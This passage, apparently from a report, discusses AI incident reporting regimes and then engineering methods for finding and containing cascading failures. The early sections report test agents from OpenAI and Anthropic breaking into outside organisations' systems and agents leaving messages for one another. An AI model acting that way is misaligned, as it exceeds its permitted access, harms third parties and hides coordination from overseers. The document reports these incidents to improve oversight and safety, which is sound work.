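None of the incidents in the first table clearly meets these definitions, since the companies have reported no deaths or injuries. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials put the Hugging Face breach below their threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, perhaps because the AI Act has separate reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to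 investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the signs in May.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference to Anthropic's three July cases. Anthropic published its report six days after finding them, but the April incidents had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. A duty to keep and search test records would address the delay in finding incidents. GovAI wants the law to specify which records developers must keep. It also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

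Published figures for disclosure delay depend on which event the delay is measured from. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a count by the security company Manifold, which found a median of 70 days between the first action in an incident and its disclosure. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection, 10 days after the break-in began, and 70 days after an agent left its first message for others.

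No US federal law requires companies to report AI incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and the White House's September accord with AI companies sets no reporting deadlines. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it is now designing a reporting process. Delo notes that the force is not a regulator, so it is unclear what it would do about a company that did not disclose an incident.

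These rules also assume that a developer can see what its models are doing. But anyone can download an open model for free and run it on their own computer, where the developer receives no logs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for independent reporting on open models and agents. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration in June, in which publicly available models powered a self-spreading program that adapted to each new device.

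### What the public databases collect

Anyone can report an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system to the AI Incident Database, which encourages reports with a leaderboard of contributors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news reports for incidents. It counts an event as an incident only if harm actually occurred, and lists hazards separately.

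Submitted reports and press coverage both depend on somebody noticing the incident and making it public. Anthropic managed to contact two of its three victims in July, and neither had detected the break-in, so they could not have submitted a report or told a journalist. Press coverage also favours famous companies. If journalists cover half of the incidents at a well-known company and 5% of those at an obscure one, the well-known company will look ten times as dangerous even if both have the same number of incidents.

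News reports can distort the timing as well. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), dated 10 August, covers the incidents at Irregular involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Anthropic's three incidents again. Counting entries by date would give two events in late summer, but there were at least five, some of them dating from April. Companies were also searching old records after July, so a rise in published incidents that autumn doesn't show that agents were misbehaving more often.

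Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a failure that recurs, or harms many people, is one incident or many. Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents, while UK AISI counted 19 events within one set of tests. Manifold lists 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, fewer than the number of organisations OpenAI notified after a single review. A database could report runs, events and affected organisations separately, so that researchers could compare counts of the same thing.

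The public databases also rarely show how much activity produced the incidents, but Singapore's transport regulator does so for self-driving vehicles. CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* describes seven incidents, including a near miss, and reports 189,300 kilometres driven from January to September. If all seven happened in that period, the rate is 3.7 per 100,000 kilometres, which the regulator can compare with later quarters. Readers can calculate a similar rate from Anthropic's 141,006 runs, but not from a list of news stories.

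### How aviation collects near misses

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. NASA analysts read each report, warn the FAA or an airport about urgent hazards without naming the reporter, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

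The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report mistakes that nobody else may have noticed.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and several of the conditions that make the aviation system work are missing:

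- **A neutral recipient.** Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treat the choice between a regulator and another agency as a basic design decision. AI companies have no counterpart to NASA that both they and the regulators have agreed to use.
- **Protection for the reporter.** GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would shield companies that report early and candidly from some penalties.
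- **A witness.** A pilot usually knows that another aircraft came too close. Nobody was watching when Anthropic's agents broke into real systems, and the only evidence was in the logs. Confidentiality can't produce a report of something that no person has seen.
- **Anonymity.** Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Removing the company's name from a report about roughly 700 cooperating test agents would hide very little.

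A reporting scheme for AI would probably need automated searches of test logs as well as protection for people who report incidents. It could hide identities better if it also included the many businesses that use agents.

### The case against wide reporting

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge the most practical objection, which is that a wider duty would add work for companies and authorities, especially if people have to read every report. Suppose there are 50 harmful incidents a year and 100 times as many near misses, and each near-miss report takes an analyst two hours. The near-miss reports would then take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts, which a government could easily afford. But if "near miss" included every blocked action by every agent, there could be millions of reports, and analysts would have the same trouble as engineers with too many alarms. The definition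 therefore needs a threshold, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test.

Many reports would also be poor. In Manifold's count, only 24% of disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% identified the exact model and version. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that a first report cover only which system was involved, how it was being used, the type and rough scale of harm, and the suspected cause, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports would add detail under the same reference number. OpenAI's disclosures roughly followed this pattern. Its July announcement was enough to start Anthropic's search, and the full technical report came 36 days later. In the meantime, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted people calling for more information, including Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted others to be able to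 learn from the breach.

Companies can also object that a detailed report might help attackers, expose customers' data or reveal trade secrets. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. A confidential channel would reduce these risks, because investigators could see the details while the public and competitors saw only a summary. It would also create a target for hackers, since one archive would describe weaknesses at every major AI company.

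Liability is harder to deal with. A company that reports a break-in by its own agent gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, or even not to search its logs. A safe harbour would weaken that incentive, but if it is too broad, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting promptly. Aviation compromises by protecting people who report honest mistakes but not those involved in accidents or crimes. An AI version could waive regulators' penalties for near misses while leaving victims free to sue over damage. That would encourage reports of near misses, but a company that had caused damage would still have a reason to stay quiet, so reporting needs to be mandatory in those cases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favours combining mandatory and voluntary reporting.

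Neely thinks voluntary reports can achieve much of this before any law does. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI both published accounts of the October incident, although no regulator required it, and Neely argues that each was open because it knew the other would publish. Epoch AI also proposed that testing firms obtain consent before tests, monitor them as they run and report fully afterwards. But the pressure to be open exists only when both sides know what happened. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, which could have said nothing.

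## Searching for cascades that have not happened before

Shared reports help only with failures that have already happened to somebody. Engineers have to search for a cascade that has never happened anywhere, and the conditions behind it may each be harmless alone. Microsoft's November 2026 outage, for example, happened only when reduced capacity, redirected traffic and an afternoon peak combined with a hidden defect.

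Suppose a team lists 50 conditions that could cause trouble, such as an empty cache, a slow network link or a server group out of service. The number of different sets of three is

(50 × 49 × 48)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 19,600

There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three conditions from 200. At ten minutes a test, trying every set of three without a break would take 136 days for 50 conditions and 25 years for 200, by which time the software would be very different.

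Sets of three or four conditions may be large enough for this search. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that software failures in several fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. NIST (2016) reports that neither its researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six conditions.

One test can also cover many sets. If an engineer switches on 25 of the 50 conditions at random, that test includes 2,300 sets of three, and 100 such tests have a better than 92% chance of including all 19,600. Software testers get by with fewer tests by using a covering array, a planned list of tests that includes every small combination. This works well for settings that should be harmless together, such as different browsers and operating systems, but it works badly for faults. A service with 25 things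 wrong at once will almost certainly fail, and the engineer won't know which three caused the failure.

Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, but many cascades do depend on them. The AWS outage of October 2025, for example, required one program to overwrite a plan just as another was deleting old ones.

### How often to expect something new

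Incident records can't show what an unseen cascade will look like, but an operator can use them to estimate how often something new will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ *f*₁/*n*

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of incidents. With 30 such types among 150 incidents, the chance is 20%.

This works because each incident in the archive can be compared with the other 149. For 30 of the 150 incidents, none of the others is of the same type, so 20% would have been new to an archive of all the others. The next incident will be compared with 150 incidents, nearly the same number, so its chance of being a new type should also be about 20%.

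Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using it when a long series of tests has found no errors. An error would be a new type of result, so the chance that the next test reveals an error is at most the chance that it produces any new type of result.

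The estimate is rough because it rests on only 150 incidents. If ten other types appeared exactly twice, the 95% range would be about 11% to 29%. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), gives a minimum number of types still missing from the archive, where *f*₂ is the number of types seen twice. Here that is 900/20, or 45.

The chance that an incident will be of a new type can differ greatly between parts of a system. The recurrence rates that Yang and colleagues measured on Azure's GPU clusters imply that types seen only once made up at most 11% of GPU incidents but at least 79% of framework incidents.

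The estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the old ones. A new serving engine adds types of failure that no old record could contain, and a patch removes others. An operator can check whether the mix has changed by counting how many of the last 50 incidents were of a type not yet in the archive when they occurred. Slightly more than 20% would be normal, because the archive was smaller then, but if 18 of the 50 were new, the system has probably changed too much for the 20% estimate to be reliable.

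Loosely defined categories distort the estimate further. If engineers merge similar types until only six incidents are unique, it falls to 4%, and if they describe every incident in enough detail to make it unique, the estimate rises to 100%, although the service has not changed. A sensible rule is to count two incidents as the same type if the same response would have worked for both. Even then, the estimate measures how often new types of incident occur, not how large they are, and a new cascade may consist entirely of familiar faults in an unfamiliar combination.

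### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's work at MIT, starts from the outcome to avoid rather than a list of faults. Engineers draw the system as control loops, in which a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about its state. They then look for control actions that would put the system in a hazard state, meaning one that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that this can happen while every component in the loop is working properly.

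Suppose the clinics' AI provider lets an agent decide how many of its three server groups to run, to save electricity when traffic is light. The analysis has four steps.

1. Define the loss and the hazard. The loss is that clinics can't take bookings. The hazard is that the running groups couldn't carry the traffic if one of them failed.
2. Draw the loop. The agent can start or stop a group, and its feedback is the number of answers the groups return each second.
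3. List the unsafe control actions. There are four possible types, shown in the table.
4. Work out how each could happen. The agent may decide wrongly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its command may not arrive, or the servers may carry it out wrongly.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The agent doesn't start a group before the morning rush |
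| The action itself is wrong | It stops a group that the service needs |
| The timing or order is wrong | It stops an old group before the replacement has loaded its model |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | It keeps stopping groups after traffic has begun to rise |

The danger comes from the feedback. If one group fails at 240 requests a second, the other two fall behind and the number of answers drops to, say, 60 a second. The agent treats this as a fall in demand and stops another group. The agent, the servers and the counter have all worked as designed, so a search for broken components would find nothing. Measuring arriving requests instead of answers fixes this.

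Google had an outage of this kind in 2021, which its engineers describe in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the quotas of services that used less than their share. For one critical service, it received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no alert that the change was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what is probably the same case and gives the delay as 30 days. An alert at the start of the delay would have given engineers weeks to intervene.

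Google says that its analyses took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. It doesn't say how many of these would have happened, or how many outages the analysed systems went on to have. In its slides for SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, Google promises a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". The list can be comprehensive only for the system as drawn. A dependency that nobody knows about won't be in the drawing, which Holthaus says typically has 10 to 15 boxes at Google. Holthaus also reports that most people who took Google's workshop didn't go on to analyse their own systems.

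Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the abilities of the model in use. An operator would break this requirement for a few hours by doing the steps in the wrong order, installing a more capable model in the morning and its new safeguards in the afternoon.

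### Breaking things on purpose

Paul and Nandy used fault injection to evaluate safeguards, but engineers can also use it to search for weaknesses. Netflix does this in its live service because it has no test copy of comparable size. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes Netflix's platform, which sends some users' traffic to servers with an injected fault and compares those users with a similar group whose servers have no injected fault. Most of these experiments slow down or break one service at a time, so they can't find failures that occur only when two services have faults at once.

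Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, used lineage-driven fault injection to choose combinations at Netflix. The method starts from a request that succeeded and asks what would have had to fail to prevent it. Suppose a clinic's booking can go through the load balancer (*L*) to the main model (*M*), or through the load balancer to a backup model (*B*). The booking fails only if each route contains a fault:

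(*L* or *M*) and (*L* or *B*)

The smallest combinations that satisfy this are *L* alone, and *M* and *B* together. An engineer can test those two instead of all seven possible combinations.

The program discovers the routes as it goes. In one experiment at Netflix, it broke a cache that held ready-made lists of films, and the app still started. The trace showed other services assembling the lists from scratch. The program added this route to its model, and whenever it broke the cache after that, it also broke something in the new route.

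Starting the Netflix app involves dozens of services, with about 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of faults. Alvaro and colleagues covered them with just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which needed more than one fault. They compare their experiment count with the number of possible combinations, which makes the method look better than a comparison with 200 random experiments would. They also learned to treat missing data as a failure, because some faults stopped users' devices from reporting errors.

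Later work has made the search faster. In *FastFI*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on 32 types of request in small benchmark systems. Lineage-driven injection needed an average of 661 experiments to find every harmful combination, two refinements of it needed 604 and 608, and FastFI needed 163. FastFI saves experiments mainly by discarding old candidates whenever it discovers a new route. Six of the request types account for 77% of the experiments that lineage-driven injection needed, but FastFI also needed fewer on the other 26, averaging about 54 compared with 184.

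Tan and colleagues also found that engineers can't safely assume a result from one type of request applies to another. When they broke a shop's recommendation service, the product page and the shopping cart failed but the checkout still worked, because the programs that call the service handle its errors differently.

### Loops that no single test triggers

All these methods look for faults that make a request fail. A self-sustaining cascade is harder to trigger because each step may need its own conditions. On 30 July 2024, AWS restarted some servers in a routine upgrade, and a defect moved too many small blocks of data onto a few other servers. Those servers had to send very large status reports, which arrived late. The management software treated the delay as a failure, removed the servers and moved their data to others, which then failed in the same way. To reproduce this, a test would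 need both low-traffic data and enough blocks to delay the reports.

*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2025) searches for cascades without needing a single test that combines every condition for one. The program injects a fault into one of a system's existing tests and records which new faults appear. If fault A causes fault B in one test, and B causes A in another, the program joins the two into a possible loop. It also roughly checks whether the conditions in the two tests could occur together.

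In tests on five widely used open-source systems for storing and processing data, CSnake found 15 new self-sustaining cascades. The systems' developers had confirmed five of them and fixed two.

| Search method | Cascades found |
|---|---|
| CSnake | 15 of 15 |
| The same number of injections, chosen at random | 7 of 15 |
| One fault at a time, watching whether it causes itself | 4 of 15 |
| Standard random-testing tools, on two of the systems | 0 of 5 |

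The table includes only the 15 cascades that CSnake found, so it can't show which cascades the other methods found that CSnake missed, or how many all of them missed. CSnake also raises many false alarms. It reported 121 distinct groups of loops, of which only 17 were real, including two duplicates. When the researchers allowed at most one artificial delay in each loop, it reported 54 groups, of which 16 were real. That 30% precision is acceptable because a false alarm before a release takes up some of an engineer's time but doesn't interrupt customers. The method needs the system's code and tests, so a customer can't use it on a supplier's service. Qian and colleagues couldn't apply it to the AWS case for the same reason.

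Language models can now design and run such experiments. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, which uses language models in separate steps to define normal operation, write the experiment's code, run it, and change the system if it fails. The paper's case studies show that ChaosEater can complete this cycle, but they don't measure how often it finds a weakness that an engineer would have missed. The main benefit may be cheaper tests for companies that have no specialists. A model trained on published incidents may also tend to suggest familiar failures, which would make it least useful for finding new ones.

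### Searching a simulated system

Engineers can use a simulation to test many simultaneous failures. In *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, Eppstein and Hines (2012) searched a model of the Polish power grid, with 2,896 lines and transformers, for combinations of failures that start cascades. No single failure could cause a large blackout in the model, but there are about four million pairs of failures and four billion sets of three to check.

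Their method begins with a disaster and shrinks it.

1. Break 80 randomly chosen parts at once, and repeat until a set causes a large blackout.
2. Try random halves of that set until one still causes a blackout, keep it and halve it again. Below 20 parts, remove a third at a time.
3. When five parts are left, put them back one by one, and stop when every remaining part is necessary.

The search found 148,243 sets of two to five failures that cause large cascades. A few parts appeared in a disproportionate share of them, so grid operators could prevent many of these cascades by strengthening those parts. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs*, explain that the method works because a set that causes a cascade usually still does so when more failures are added. An AI service might have more exceptions. For example, a failed login system may keep users out and so prevent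 the overload that another fault would have caused.

Eppstein and Hines also estimated how many dangerous sets remained undiscovered, using reasoning similar to the Good-Turing estimate. If a search has found 900 different pairs and only one in ten of its latest finds is new, it has found about 90% of the dangerous pairs, so the total is about 1,000. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) combined the dangerous sets with the probability of each outage to estimate the risk of cascading failure.

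A simulation can reveal unexpected combinations only of the mechanisms it includes. The Polish model leaves out voltage collapse and human operators' decisions. A grid model without the data centres' rule about counting voltage dips could not have predicted the 2024 event in Virginia, however many combinations its users tried. Isaacs and colleagues' models of a server's vulnerable region have the same limit.

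Stress tests on real equipment include mechanisms that nobody thought to model, but they cover far fewer combinations than models do. Their results also depend on the equipment tested, which was the weakness of Microsoft's load tests before the November outage.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to intervene.

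Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Valves on the backup water supply were shut when they should have been open. The operators, misled by their instruments, then reduced the emergency cooling. He thought that extra safety devices often make such accidents more likely because they add more parts that can interact. The AWS failover that removed healthy equipment in October 2025 is a good recent example.

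He also saw a dilemma in managing these systems. People on the spot need freedom to deal with unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures, and an organisation can't fully provide both.

A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to manage it: US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The group called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Authority follows rank in routine work, but in an emergency it moves to whoever knows most. Crews train constantly, check each other's work and report their own mistakes without expecting punishment.

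Both sides' evidence is weaker than it looks. Perrow relied heavily on accidents, and the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, so both had the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings found in research on tipping points. A good record can also be due to luck, since an organisation that averages 0.15 major accidents a year, or about one every seven years, has a 5% chance of going 20 years without any. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so he could always reply that a safe organisation's system wasn't complex or tightly coupled enough.

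Scott Sagan tried a fairer test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The United States had never had an accidental nuclear war, so its control of nuclear weapons seemed to support the high-reliability view. Sagan searched its history for near misses and found many. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Either event alone would have been harmless. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, but none of the near misses led to war, so the history does not rule out the high-reliability view.

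In 2009, Leveson and three colleagues criticised both theories for treating safety and reliability as the same thing. A system can be unsafe even if all its parts are perfectly reliable, as in the example of the agent that stops server groups. This is the argument for analysing control loops instead of counting component failures.

For AI infrastructure, Perrow is probably right that the search will never be complete, since every release can add new combinations. Some accidents can still be prevented, though, and a simple rule would have prevented the AWS outage. The Berkeley research suggests that an organisation's habits affect how often accidents happen, but its lessons may not transfer easily to AI companies. A carrier's crew practises the same operations on the same ship for months, whereas an AI company often changes its software and can't rehearse with next month's version.

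### Why warnings look obvious afterwards

After an accident, hindsight bias makes it easy to say that someone should have seen it coming. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this bias in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known historical conflict and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

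Now that we know OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the messages they left for each other in May and the server they overloaded in July look like clear warnings. To judge how clear they were at the time, an investigator would need to know how many other oddities the same teams saw that spring and how many of those led to no harm. If engineers notice 30 odd things a day, they see nearly 11,000 a year, and investigators will pick out the few that preceded the break-in.

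As evidence for STPA, Google's account of its quota outage has the same weakness. The article says the scenario of a wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out" of the analysis, but the outage had already happened, so the authors may have known where to look.

An operator can test its warnings without this bias by hiding the outcomes from reviewers. Suppose reviewers receive the records of 100 mornings, ten of which came before an outage, and have to pick those ten. By guessing, they would get one right on average. If they get four right, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time, the records probably contained a usable warning. The test works only if the reviewers don't remember the outages and someone has removed any notes that engineers added later.

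### Limiting damage without knowing the cause

Even if no search can find every cascade, an operator can still limit the damage. Hoff (2023) argues in *A Proposal for Infrastructure Adaptation and Cascading Failures for Black Swans* that the usual approach of imagining the worst outcome and building something to withstand it is increasingly inadequate. The alternative is to assume that something will fail for a reason nobody imagined. Isolation and load shedding both fit this assumption because neither requires a diagnosis.

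Isolation requires more spare capacity. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers on average, and demand varies at random with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. To cover three standard deviations, a single shared pool needs 1,000 + 3 × √1,000, or about 1,095 servers. Ten separate cells that each need 100 on average would need 100 + 3 × √100 = 130 each, or 1,300 in total. The additional 205 servers, a 19% increase, would cost about $10 million a year at $50,000 each.

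Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often new cascades happen and how well the barriers work. If the operator has one serious cascade a year and the Good-Turing estimate of 20% applies to serious cascades, it should expect a new kind about every five years. Suppose each new cascade would cost $100 million if it spread everywhere and $10 million if it stayed in one cell. Perfect barriers would save $18 million a year on average, so isolation pays for itself if the barriers hold at least 57% of the time. Isolation would also contain some familiar cascades, which would add to the savings.

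Barriers do fail, as Microsoft's did when its outage spread between regions, and they can't stop a defect that every cell already has. The operator can reduce that risk by updating cells one at a time, but with a two-day wait between them, a security patch takes 18 days to reach the last of ten. Silent degradation is even harder to contain, because a bad model update may look healthy in the first cell throughout the wait.

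An engineer can test a barrier without guessing what will go wrong. Shutting down each of the ten cells in turn and checking that the others keep working takes ten tests rather than 1,313,400. These tests won't cover every way a failure could cross a barrier, but they would reveal a shared database or login system that nobody had put on the map.

As a last resort, the clinics could work without the service by keeping a telephone line and a paper diary for each doctor, which would still work after any failure of the chips, the cloud or the model. If two people at each of 20 clinics practised this for an hour every three months, it would take 160 hours of staff time a year. Bookings would be slow and some patients would have to wait. The clinics would also need a recent printed copy of the appointments, because they couldn't get one after the service failed.
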